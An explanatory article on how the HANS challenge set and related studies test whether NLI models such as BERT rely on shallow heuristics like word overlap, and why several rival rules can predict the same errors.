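# When several shallow rules predict the same errors on a language-inference challenge set

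## What does a challenge set test, and which shallow rules are suspected?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another sentence, the hypothesis, true or false, or leaves it undetermined. Researchers use it to measure how well a language-processing model handles meaning. But a model can also reach the right answer by a shallow rule, or heuristic, which uses surface features of the text, such as shared words, and is often but not always right. A challenge set is a set of test items built so that a suspected shallow rule gives wrong answers on a known part of them. If a model fails on exactly that part, this is evidence that it uses the suspected rule, but not proof, because another shallow rule may predict the same wrong answers.

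The main example is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019).

### The task and its training data

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge," meaning that whenever the premise is true, so is the hypothesis. Swapping the two people in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge," which no longer entails the hypothesis. The two premises contain the same words and differ only in grammar.

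NLI datasets usually have three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true, "contradiction" means that it must be false, and "neutral" means that it could be either. "Non-entailment" covers both contradiction and neutral.

Most of the models discussed here learned the task from MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took the premises from ten kinds of English text, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. They showed each premise to a crowdworker, a person who does small paid tasks online, and asked them to write one hypothesis that is definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one that is definitely incorrect. This method produces many labelled pairs,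 with equal numbers for each label. It also leaves the wording of every hypothesis to people who have to invent many of them quickly.

The habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses show in the data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier that saw only the hypotheses. It labeled about 54% of one MNLI test set correctly, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label. Words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" signal contradiction, presumably because negating something is a quick way to write a false sentence. Entailed hypotheses often look like the premise with some words removed. In SNLI, an older dataset collected in the same way, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Gururangan and colleagues report similar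 trends in MNLI.

A cue is a surface feature that triggers a shallow rule. One cue is full word overlap, where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In the MNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs with full overlap that support the rule "full overlap means entailment" and 261 that contradict it, so a model that follows the rule is right on 89% of these pairs. When the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, 1,274 pairs support the rule and 72 contradict it, so the model is right on 95%. Because training adjusts a model to reduce its errors across the whole dataset, a few hundred exceptions among almost 400,000 pairs do little to make it learn anything more demanding.

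### Why an ordinary test set cannot expose the rule

Researchers usually measure a trained model's accuracy on pairs held back from training. In MNLI, crowdworkers wrote those pairs under the same instructions as the training pairs, so exceptions to the overlap rule are presumably about as rare among them. At that rate, 20,000 test pairs would include about 13 exceptions, and a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

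McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, suggested that such pairs are rare because a worker who has to write something false about "Alice believes Mary is lying" is unlikely to think of "Alice believes Mary." In a pilot study for HANS, they therefore built 88 such pairs themselves and tested five neural networks on them. The networks had scored between 61% and 75% on MNLI, but scored between 3% and 24% on the new pairs.

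The same difficulty arises with newer models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from MNLI pairs, which leaves many items that a human reader can hardly label. Models that answer directly, without reasoning first, kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, the same deletion left only 14% to 29%. Yet the large language models in the study could also do without the best-known cues, since all eight scored between 93% and 98% on newly written items that avoid them. A model can get a high MNLI score by exploiting cues or by drawing the inference, and a challenge set is meant to distinguish the two.

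### The construction of HANS

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to test for three rules. Each rule predicts "entailment" when the two sentences overlap in a certain way. The third refers to a parse tree, a diagram of how the words of a sentence group into phrases and clauses.

| Rule | Answer "entailment" when | Item where the rule is right | Item where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap rule | every hypothesis word occurs in the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
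| Subsequence rule | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent rule | the hypothesis is a complete phrase or clause in the premise's parse tree | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

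The rules nest: a pair that triggers the constituent rule triggers the other two as well.

When the cue is present, an item is rule-consistent if the rule gives the correct answer and rule-inconsistent if it gives the wrong one. For each of the three rules, McCoy and colleagues wrote five rule-consistent and five rule-inconsistent templates, which are sentence frames with open slots. In one template, the premise is a noun phrase, a preposition, a second noun phrase and a verb, and the hypothesis is the second noun phrase and the verb. For example, the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" is paired with the hypothesis "The actor ran." A program filled each template with different words 1,000 times, producing 10,000 items per rule and 30,000 in all, half of them rule-consistent.

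Templates let the designers control which other cues a model could use. Every noun in HANS is a plausible subject or object for the verbs around it. If the set included "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis as absurd without considering the premise. Some items depend on how a particular verb is used, as when "believed" takes a whole clause. For these, the designers used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction, so that a model has had a chance to learn them. They also kept the three groups of items distinct. The hypothesis is never an unbroken stretch of the premise in items for the lexical overlap rule, and it is never a complete phrase or clause of the premise in items for the subsequence rule.

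HANS has two labels where MNLI has three, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in many of the items. For example, if "The actor was helped by the judge" is true, the actor may have helped the judge too, which suggests "neutral". But someone who says this seems to imply that the help went one way, which suggests "contradiction". McCoy and colleagues let the models choose among the three MNLI labels and then counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as non-entailment. Merging the labels before training gave similar results. If anything, the merger makes the rule-inconsistent items easier, because a model that picked among its three labels at random would be right on two thirds of them, while the official chance level is 50%.

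### The result of 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis. It is a "bag-of-words" model because it has no information about word order. ESIM processes each sentence as a sequence of words. SPINN combines words into larger and larger phrases, following a parse tree supplied with the sentence. BERT, then among the strongest language models, had already been trained on a very large body of text.

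The four models scored between 67% and 84% on the ordinary MNLI test set. On the rule-consistent items of HANS, they scored between 93% and 100% for each of the three rules. On the rule-inconsistent items, nine of the twelve accuracies (one for each model and rule) were below 10%, and the highest was 16%.

The human results suggest that hard or badly labelled items do not explain these figures. Three linguists who did not know HANS averaged 97%. Crowdworkers found the items harder than those of MNLI and averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well on entailment items (75%) and non-entailment items (77%), whereas the models' errors were almost all on non-entailment items.

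McCoy and colleagues described this behaviour as "consistent with" the use of the three rules. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the stronger claim that the low scores suggest the models have adopted these rules. The first wording is safer because the scores record the models' answers but don't show how the models arrived at them.

The lopsided pattern has since weakened but not disappeared. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on MNLI again, and it scored 52% on HANS overall, barely above chance. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with more extensive pretraining, scored 74%. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two much larger models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a small part of MNLI. Both scored at least 92% on MNLI and above 99% on the entailment items of HANS, but only 39%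 and 45% on the non-entailment items. Results vary widely for models that receive the task as a written instruction, without this kind of NLI training. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 was right on all the non-entailment items they drew from the lexical overlap group, 73.5% of those for the subsequence rule and 80% of those for the constituent rule. Under the same conditions, LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 42%, 6% and 1%.

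### Other rules that fit the same errors

The 2019 models answered "entailment" on almost every HANS item. Any rule that gives this answer on these items is a candidate explanation, and earlier work on NLI had already found several.

One uncertainty is how much overlap a model needs before it predicts "entailment". It might respond only to unbroken word sequences or complete phrases, or it might follow a looser rule and accept any hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, examined 100 errors of a strong MNLI model and attributed 29% of them to word overlap. They meant the looser rule, under which a large overlap makes the model more likely to predict "entailment" and a very small one makes it more likely to predict "neutral".

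A model may also ignore word order. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) tested the model InferSent on pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman." It mostly answered "entailment". A model that ignores word order would give this answer because it treats the two sentences as identical, and every sentence entails itself.

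A rule linking negation words to contradiction relates to these errors less directly. In the error analysis by Naik and colleagues, 13% of the mistakes involved a strong negation word, such as "no" or "not", that led to the answer "contradiction". Sentences like those in the table above contain no such words, so a model that relies on negation has one less reason to predict contradiction. Short hypotheses could also push a model toward entailment. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the SNLI hypotheses with five words or fewer are entailments, and HANS has many hypotheses this short, such as "The lawyer danced." The same study found length to be a weaker signal in MNLI, which makes it a less likely explanation for models trained on that dataset. Still, an automated search of MNLI by Ravuru and Srivastava again found that word overlap, negation and hypothesis length were associated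 with particular labels.

The simplest candidate is a response bias, a general preference for one answer whatever the item. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 100% on the rule-consistent half of HANS and 0% on the rest, very close to the four models' results. But it would score only about 33% on MNLI, where the four models scored at least 67%. If a response bias explains the HANS result, it must therefore affect sentences like those in HANS but not ordinary MNLI pairs.

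## Why can different rules predict the same errors?

A shallow rule r takes an item x, here a premise and a hypothesis, and returns an answer r(x). An item is discriminating for two rules r and s when r(x) ≠ s(x). On every other item, a model's answer matches either both rules or neither, so these items give no reason to prefer one rule over the other, however many the test contains.

HANS makes agreement between rules especially likely because it has only two labels. The only wrong answer on a non-entailment item is "entailment", so any two rules that fail on the item give the same answer, even if one counts words and the other looks for complete phrases.

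Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, addressed the same problem in vision research, where neural networks serve as rival models of how people recognise images. Networks that classify ordinary test images almost perfectly must agree on most of them, so people's answers to those images do little to show which network is more like human vision. Golan and his coauthors therefore generated images on which two networks disagree, such as an image that one network classifies as a 7 and the other as a 3. A person's answer to such an image counts against at least one network. It can also count against both, since people saw no digit at all in many of the images. With only two labels, however, a model's answer to an item on which two rules disagree must match one of them, even if the model follows neither, so one matching answer is only weak support for that rule.

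### One-way and two-way rules

McCoy and colleagues defined their rules only for items where the cue is present. Their lexical overlap rule, for example, is one-way, because it makes no prediction when the premise lacks a word from the hypothesis. A two-way, or if-and-only-if, rule predicts "entailment" when there is full overlap and "non-entailment" otherwise. The looser overlap rule that Naik and colleagues had in mind also covers pairs with very low overlap. Two researchers can therefore both use the term "overlap rule" and expect different predictions on most sentence pairs.

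The MNLI training data support the one-way rule much better than the two-way rule. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) found 2,139 entailments, 69 neutral pairs and 172 contradictions among the full-overlap pairs in a set of 391,722 training pairs. The one-way rule is therefore right on about 90% of the pairs it applies to. But those 2,139 pairs are only 1.6% of all entailments, and the two-way rule would get the other 98.4% wrong. With neutral and contradiction merged, the two-way rule would be right on 67.2% of all pairs, compared with 66.7% for always answering "non-entailment". A model that does well on MNLI must be doing something else on most pairs.

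Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs, grouped by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. With full overlap, BERT was right on 99.7% of the entailments and 13.3% of the non-entailments. With at least 80% but not full overlap, the figures were 92.9% and 83.0%, and with no overlap they were 61.6% and 95.2%. These results fit a one-way rule that full overlap means entailment, combined with some other process that makes "non-entailment" answers more likely as overlap falls. They don't fit a model that always answers "entailment", which would get every non-entailment wrong, or one that follows the strict two-way rule, which would get every entailment below full overlap wrong. The shift towards "non-entailment" may partly reflect difficulty, since recognising an entailment without shared words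 takes more knowledge of vocabulary.

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found the opposite tendency, toward entailment. They took MNLI training pairs on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence and misspelled some words, which reduces the overlap a model can detect. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 percentage points on entailments and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions. The label a model falls back on when the cue is absent seems to depend on the kind of item. If researchers don't specify that label, they can fit almost any result on items without the cue to the rule they suspect.

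### Predictions item by item

Every rule in the table below has a stated fallback. The overlap, subsequence and constituent rules are two-way. The negation rule predicts "non-entailment" when the premise contains a negation word that the hypothesis lacks, and "entailment" otherwise. The shorter-hypothesis rule predicts "entailment" when the hypothesis has fewer words than the premise, and "non-entailment" otherwise. The first three items are of the kinds found in HANS, the "tapes" item comes from the pilot study by McCoy and Linzen, and the "couple" item is an SNLI pair that Rajaee and colleagues use as an example of zero overlap. E stands for entailment and N for non-entailment.

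| Item | Correct | Always "entailment" | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Negation | Shorter hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swap:** The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | N | E | E | N | N | E | N |
| **Senator:** The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | N | E | E | E | N | E | E |
| **Actor:** If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | N | E | E | E | E | E | E |
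| **Tapes:** They heard the tapes are of no importance. → They heard the tapes. | N | E | E | E | N | N | E |
| **Couple:** A couple sits in the grass. → People are outside. | E | E | N | N | N | E | E |

No two rules have the same column, so these five items would be enough to identify which rule a model followed if it always followed one of the six. Real models sometimes deviate from a rule, so the comparison has to be statistical. The next table lists the items that separate each pair of rules.

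| | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Negation | Shorter hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always "entailment"** | couple | swap, couple | swap, senator, tapes, couple | tapes | swap |
| **Lexical overlap** | | swap | swap, senator, tapes | tapes, couple | swap, couple |
| **Subsequence** | | | senator, tapes | swap, tapes, couple | couple |
| **Constituent** | | | | swap, senator, couple | senator, tapes, couple |
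| **Negation** | | | | | swap, tapes |

The "actor" item is not in this table. All six rules give the same wrong answer on it, so a model's failure there fits all of them equally well. A correct answer would be more informative because it would contradict all six.

Without the "couple" item, always answering "entailment" gives the same answers as the lexical overlap rule, and the subsequence rule gives the same answers as the shorter-hypothesis rule. If the "tapes" item is removed too, the negation rule gives the same answers as the lexical overlap rule and always answering "entailment". A correct answer can be as ambiguous as an error, since the negation rule and the constituent rule both get the "tapes" item right. Most of the correct answers in McCoy and Linzen's pilot came from items like this one, and nearly all of them disappeared when the researchers deleted the negation words.

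In all 30,000 HANS items, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, so the set has no items like "couple". The lexical overlap rule and a rule that always answers "entailment" therefore make the same prediction on every item, and generating more items from the same templates would not change this.

The shorter-hypothesis rule makes almost the same predictions as always answering "entailment". The hypothesis is shorter than the premise in 29 of the 30 HANS templates. In the other, the subject-object swap, the two sentences are equally long. All four 2019 models answered "entailment" on at least 97% of the swaps, which contradicts the rule. But changing "shorter than the premise" to "no longer than the premise" would make the rule predict "entailment" on every item.

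Overall accuracy on HANS separates the rules even less. Always answering "entailment" and the two-way versions of the overlap, subsequence and constituent rules all score exactly 50%, the chance level, because each gives the same answer to every item within each of the three groups, and half the items in each group are entailments. Zhang and Pavlick's claim that poor performance on HANS indicates likely use of the three rules is therefore too strong for the overall score. They also report accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, which is more informative. As a check, they trained a model on synthetic pairs in which all the entailments and none of the other pairs had full overlap, and its accuracy on those HANS items fell towards zero. This confirms that a model trained to use overlap fails on the items, but it doesn't show that every failing model uses overlap.

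### Nested rules

All three rules predict failure on the "actor" item because a pair that triggers the constituent rule also triggers the other two. To tell the rules apart, a test needs items that have a broader cue but lack the narrower one. This is why it matters that McCoy and colleagues kept their three groups of items distinct. For two-way rules, the non-entailment items should then produce the following results.

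| Rule the model follows | Lexical overlap items | Subsequence items | Constituent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | fails | fails | fails |
| Subsequence | passes | fails | fails |
| Constituent | passes | passes | fails |

Failing all three groups is the least informative pattern, because a model that always answers "entailment" would also produce it. Passing the lexical overlap items but failing the other two groups is much more informative, because it rules out both the constant answer and the lexical overlap rule.

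*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports results that partly resemble the subsequence row. With 32 worked examples in its prompt, the language model was almost perfect on non-entailed lexical overlap items but had more trouble with non-entailed items whose hypothesis appeared word for word in the premise. The order was reversed on entailed items, where the model did worse when the hypothesis merely reused the premise's words. A two-way subsequence rule would produce both effects, because it defaults to "non-entailment". Differences in difficulty could also contribute, since the entailed lexical overlap items include passives and relative clauses.

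BERT's results in 2019 fit none of the three rows. It was right on about 16% of the non-entailed lexical overlap items, 4% of the subsequence items and 16% of the constituent items. If it followed the subsequence rule or the lexical overlap rule, it should do no better on constituent items than on subsequence items. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence items may be harder, or that BERT may have learned a broad rule with exceptions. Results also varied widely within the groups. Among the lexical overlap items, BERT was right on 39% of those where the premise joins two nouns with "and" and the hypothesis makes one the subject and the other the object, as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It was right on 0% of those that swap subject and object. Both kinds of item have full overlap, so a rule based on overlap alone cannot explain the difference.

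Some failures may have nothing to do with a rule. Joshi, Pan and He (2022, *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*) point out that changing an item's correct label while keeping the cue requires changing something else in the item. HANS changes the label by using constructions such as passives and words such as "probably", and a model may fail because it has not learned what they imply. To support this, they compared HANS with MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. BERT was right on 12.9% of the non-entailments in HANS and 82.5% of those in the MNLI pairs.

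But the two sets also differ in how much the paired sentences overlap, because the MNLI selection includes pairs with high but incomplete overlap. In the SNLI results of Rajaee and colleagues, BERT scored 83.0% on non-entailments with high but incomplete overlap and 13.3% on those with full overlap. These figures nearly match those of Joshi and colleagues, and they come from a set that was not built around the HANS constructions. Unfamiliar grammar may well explain some of the HANS errors, but the difference between the two sets' results is weak evidence for it.

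### Why training does not separate the rules

The rules are just as hard to tell apart in the training data. In the MNLI counts by McCoy and colleagues, the figures for lexical overlap include those for subsequences, which include those for constituents. Subtracting each narrower rule's count from the broader one's gives the number of pairs from which a model could learn the difference.

| Cue in the MNLI training pair | Entailment | Non-entailment |
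|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis is a constituent of the premise | 1,004 | 58 |
| Unbroken stretch, but not a constituent | 270 | 14 |
| Full overlap, but not an unbroken stretch | 884 | 189 |
| All pairs with full overlap | 2,158 | 261 |

The two-way subsequence and constituent rules make different predictions on only 284 pairs, or 0.07% of the training set. The lexical overlap and subsequence rules differ on another 1,073 pairs, or 0.27%. Most pairs in each group are entailments, so the broader rule is right more often. The little evidence in the training data for choosing between the rules therefore favours the broader ones, which also fail on more of HANS.

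The 261 exceptions to the overlap rule are weaker evidence against it than they first appear. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and handle these by learning to answer "contradiction" in such cases. That leaves 128 exceptions, compared with 2,158 supporting pairs. The HANS templates do not use "no" or "not", so the overlap rule makes the same errors on HANS with or without this addition.

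The cues also tend to occur together because a single habit can produce several of them. If a crowdworker writes an entailed hypothesis by removing words from the premise, as Gururangan and colleagues suggest many did, the hypothesis is shorter than the premise and contains only words from it. If the remaining words were next to each other in the premise, the hypothesis is also an unbroken stretch of it. A model trained on such pairs can associate "entailment" with any or all of these features, and its training accuracy will hardly differ whichever it uses.

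### Fitting a rule and using it

The philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour that a rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule when the rule describes it correctly, but the rule guides the behaviour only if it is part of the cause. Quine also required that the person be able to state the rule, which is too much to ask of a neural network, but the causal requirement still applies. A model's answers are "consistent with" the overlap rule if they fit it, and the model "uses" the rule if it answers "entailment" because of the overlap.

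A model's answers can fit a rule that the model doesn't use. Two of the 2019 models, DA and ESIM, both scored close to 0% on the non-entailed subsequence items, as the subsequence rule predicts. But DA cannot be using that rule, because it has no information about word order. ESIM does receive word order, but its scores are nearly identical to DA's and don't show whether it uses the subsequence rule or the lexical overlap rule.

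An association between a cue and a label in the training data also does not show that a model uses the cue. In MNLI, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when it contains the word "never", but Ravuru and Srivastava stress that this does not show whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. They first check whether the model gives the associated label unusually often on items where the cue is present and that label is wrong. Some other feature of those items could still be responsible, so they then edit out the cue while preserving the correct label and measure how the model's prediction changes. Of ten cues associated with a label, nine passed these checks for BERT and only six for RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data.

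Psychologists face the same problem with children. *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) describes a method that Robert Siegler developed for a task in which children predict which way a balance scale will tip. Some children compare only the number of weights on each side. Others also compare the distances from the centre, but only when the weights are equal. Siegler chose items so that each suspected rule predicts a different pattern of right and wrong answers, much as in the prediction table above. Later studies found that some children use rules that were not on Siegler's list, such as adding weight and distance where they should multiply them. Children whose answers fitted the rule "compare distances only if the weights are equal" also took unexpectedly long when one side had more weights but the other side's weights were farther from the centre.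 They were apparently considering distance even though the rule makes it irrelevant on those items.

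## Do models match single words, word sequences or whole phrases?

The three groups of non-entailed HANS items can distinguish these possibilities. A model that only checks for shared words should fail all three groups, one that matches word sequences should pass only the lexical overlap group, and one that matches whole phrases should fail only the constituent group.

### The 2019 models compared

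The table gives accuracy (%) on non-entailed items for the four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI. The figures in brackets are for a second set of models, for which they merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label before training.

| Model | Form in which it receives a sentence | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | unordered words | 1 (0) | 2 (0) | 3 (3) |
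| ESIM | sequence of words | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 1 (0) |
| SPINN | parse tree | 2 (6) | 6 (14) | 11 (11) |
| BERT | sequence of words, after extensive pretraining | 16 (4) | 4 (2) | 16 (20) |

DA and ESIM failed on all three kinds of overlap, as the lexical overlap rule predicts. McCoy and colleagues infer that these models may not distinguish the three kinds, but a model that always answered "entailment" would get the same scores.

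SPINN did better than the other models on subsequence items in both sets. McCoy and colleagues link this to its parse-tree input. In the tree for "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" do not form a unit, so SPINN is less likely to treat them as one. But a model that matched only complete phrases would get nearly all of these items right, and SPINN got 6% or 14%. The tree seems to make SPINN rely less on word sequences without making it follow a rule about phrases.

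BERT is the hardest model to classify, because it did worse on subsequence items than on constituent items. McCoy and colleagues suggest two explanations, harder sentence types and a broad rule with exceptions, which lead to different predictions.

Two of the difficult constructions occur in both the lexical overlap and subsequence groups, and BERT did worse on them in the subsequence group. When a prepositional phrase follows the subject, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", BERT was right on 25% of the lexical overlap items and 6% of the subsequence items. For relative clauses, the figures were 18% and 1%. This suggests that an unbroken stretch of words has an effect beyond that of difficult grammar. The comparison is imperfect because the lexical overlap hypothesis here, "The doctors saw the manager", also turns the object of the premise into a subject, which gives the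 model another sign that something has changed.

A cleaner test would add one word to the premise, as in "The senator near the lawyer often danced." This sentence is about as hard to analyse as the original, but "the lawyer danced" no longer appears in it as an unbroken sequence. Accuracy should rise if BERT matches word sequences, and stay the same if the grammar is the obstacle.

### Exceptions within a group

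An account based on exceptions should also include what triggers them. In the constituent group, BERT was right on 49% of the items where the hypothesis is the clause after "if" or a similar word, such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" with the hypothesis "The doctor resigned". When the hypothesis was the other clause, "The lawyer danced", BERT was right on 0%. It was right on 22% of the items where the hypothesis follows a verb such as "said", 8% of those with an adverb such as "probably", and 1% of those with "or".

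BERT's advantage on constituent items therefore comes almost entirely from two of the five sentence types. Without them, its constituent average would be about 3%, slightly below its subsequence score. If the designers had picked two other constructions, the puzzle might not have arisen.

The pattern fits a broad rule with exceptions tied to particular words. BERT seems to have learned that "if" or "unless" casts doubt on the clause that follows, but not how the word affects the rest of the sentence. Even this may not require much grammar, since DA, which takes words without their order as input, was right on 14% of the items with a clause after "unless" or a similar word, its best result on any non-entailed type. The presence of a word like "unless" in the premise may be enough to make a model less likely to predict "entailment" on some items.

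The lexical overlap group is just as uneven. BERT scored 39% on conjunctions but 0% on swaps of subject and object and 0% on passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". One rule per group is therefore too coarse a description of BERT. A better fit is that full overlap makes "entailment" the default answer, which certain words or arrangements sometimes override. This description is harder to refute, because one can add a new exception for every item that BERT gets right. An exception is testable only if it predicts the answers to new items with the same trigger.

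### A hundred BERT models

These figures come from one trained copy of BERT. Each group has 5,000 non-entailed items, so the choice of particular nouns and verbs can hardly have affected the figures, but the training run could have. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies on MNLI in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels.

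The copies behaved almost the same on ordinary MNLI items. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. On HANS, their results diverged for most of the non-entailed sentence types, as the table shows.

| Group | Example | Lowest accuracy (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
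| | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 0 | 12 | 35 |
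| | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. → The senator saw the actor. | 0 | 7 | 23 |
| | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. → The actors presented the doctors. | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| | The managers heard the secretary resigned. → The managers heard the secretary. | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| | The senators paid in the office danced. → The senators paid in the office. | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 14 | 41 | 70 |
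| | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 2 | 17 | 42 |
| | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author. | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 0 | 0 | 3 |

On swaps of subject and object, the 100 copies' scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%, and the 2019 BERT model scored 0%. Its weakness on subsequence items, by contrast, recurred across runs. The copies averaged 28% on the lexical overlap group, 5% on the subsequence group and 13% on the constituent group. The differences between similar constructions also persisted, with means of 41% and 12% for prepositional phrases and 33% and 7% for relative clauses.

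Hardly any copy got the passives right, while results on the other lexical overlap types varied widely. This may be because passives are the only examples in that group where deleting words from the premise, in this case "were" and "by", leaves exactly the hypothesis. A rule that predicts "entailment" whenever such deletion is possible would cover passives as well as all the subsequence and constituent items. It would also fit training data in which many crowdworkers wrote entailed hypotheses by removing words. But the copies also answered "entailment" to at least 99% of the entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors", where deletion cannot produce the hypothesis. They may instead answer "entailment" to short passives of any kind.

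In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked whether the 100 copies differ only by degree or fall into distinct groups. For each pair of copies, they mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions and measured the mixtures' loss, the measure of error that training reduces, on MNLI. Loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each location is a combination of weights and good solutions lie in valleys. Two copies lie in the same valley if the loss stays low for all the mixtures, while a rise in between means that a ridge separates them.

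Grouping the copies by the height of these ridges produced a cluster of 12 and a cluster of 88. The 12 averaged 9.6% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, and the others averaged 30.1%. On MNLI itself, the clusters scored 83.9% and 84.4%. The smaller cluster tended to do better on non-entailed constituent items. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller cluster relies on words regardless of their order, while the larger one is sensitive to grammatical structure and relies more on matching phrases.

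The evidence for separate clusters is stronger than the evidence for these two descriptions. A model that matched only phrases would pass the lexical overlap items, yet the larger cluster got about 70% of them wrong. Matching unordered words would not explain why a model did better on constituent items. The constituent scores also varied little, from 3% to 24% across all copies, and subsequence scores separated the clusters poorly. "More inclined to use word overlap" and "less inclined to use it" are safer labels.

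Not all NLI models form these clusters. RoBERTa showed no clear clusters in the same analysis, and BERT's strong clustering disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the final classifier alone before training the whole network. A claim such as "BERT uses the lexical overlap rule" needs to specify the trained copy, because the architecture, pretraining and MNLI data together don't determine whether a model learns this rule.

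### How much overlap is enough?

All HANS items have full overlap, so they do not show whether a model's answers change with the amount of overlap. Rajaee and colleagues tested the whole range of overlap with SNLI pairs. The next table gives the percentage of pairs that each MNLI-trained model labelled "entailment", calculated from their reported accuracies. A perfect model would score 100 in the columns for entailed pairs and 0 in those for non-entailed pairs.

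| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs | RoBERTa, entailed pairs | RoBERTa, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.6 | 4.8 | 77.2 | 6.4 |
| above 0, below 20% | 55.5 | 3.3 | 68.6 | 4.0 |
| 20% to below 40% | 64.5 | 4.9 | 78.5 | 6.2 |
| 40% to below 60% | 74.2 | 8.1 | 85.8 | 9.8 |
| 60% to below 80% | 85.2 | 13.8 | 91.5 | 15.5 |
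| 80% to below 100% | 92.9 | 17.0 | 95.9 | 7.3 |
| full | 99.7 | 86.7 | 99.7 | 82.4 |

A model that follows a graded overlap rule becomes steadily more likely to predict "entailment" as overlap grows. The results for entailed pairs roughly fit this pattern. At low overlap, BERT missed about four in ten entailments, a tendency toward "non-entailment" that Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias.

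The columns for non-entailed pairs do not fit the graded rule. BERT's wrong "entailment" answers rise by about three percentage points between the last two bands below full overlap, then by 70 points at full overlap. RoBERTa's errors become rarer just before the jump. Overlap may have a gradual effect, but that effect explains only a small part of the errors at full overlap, which are the errors that resemble those on HANS.

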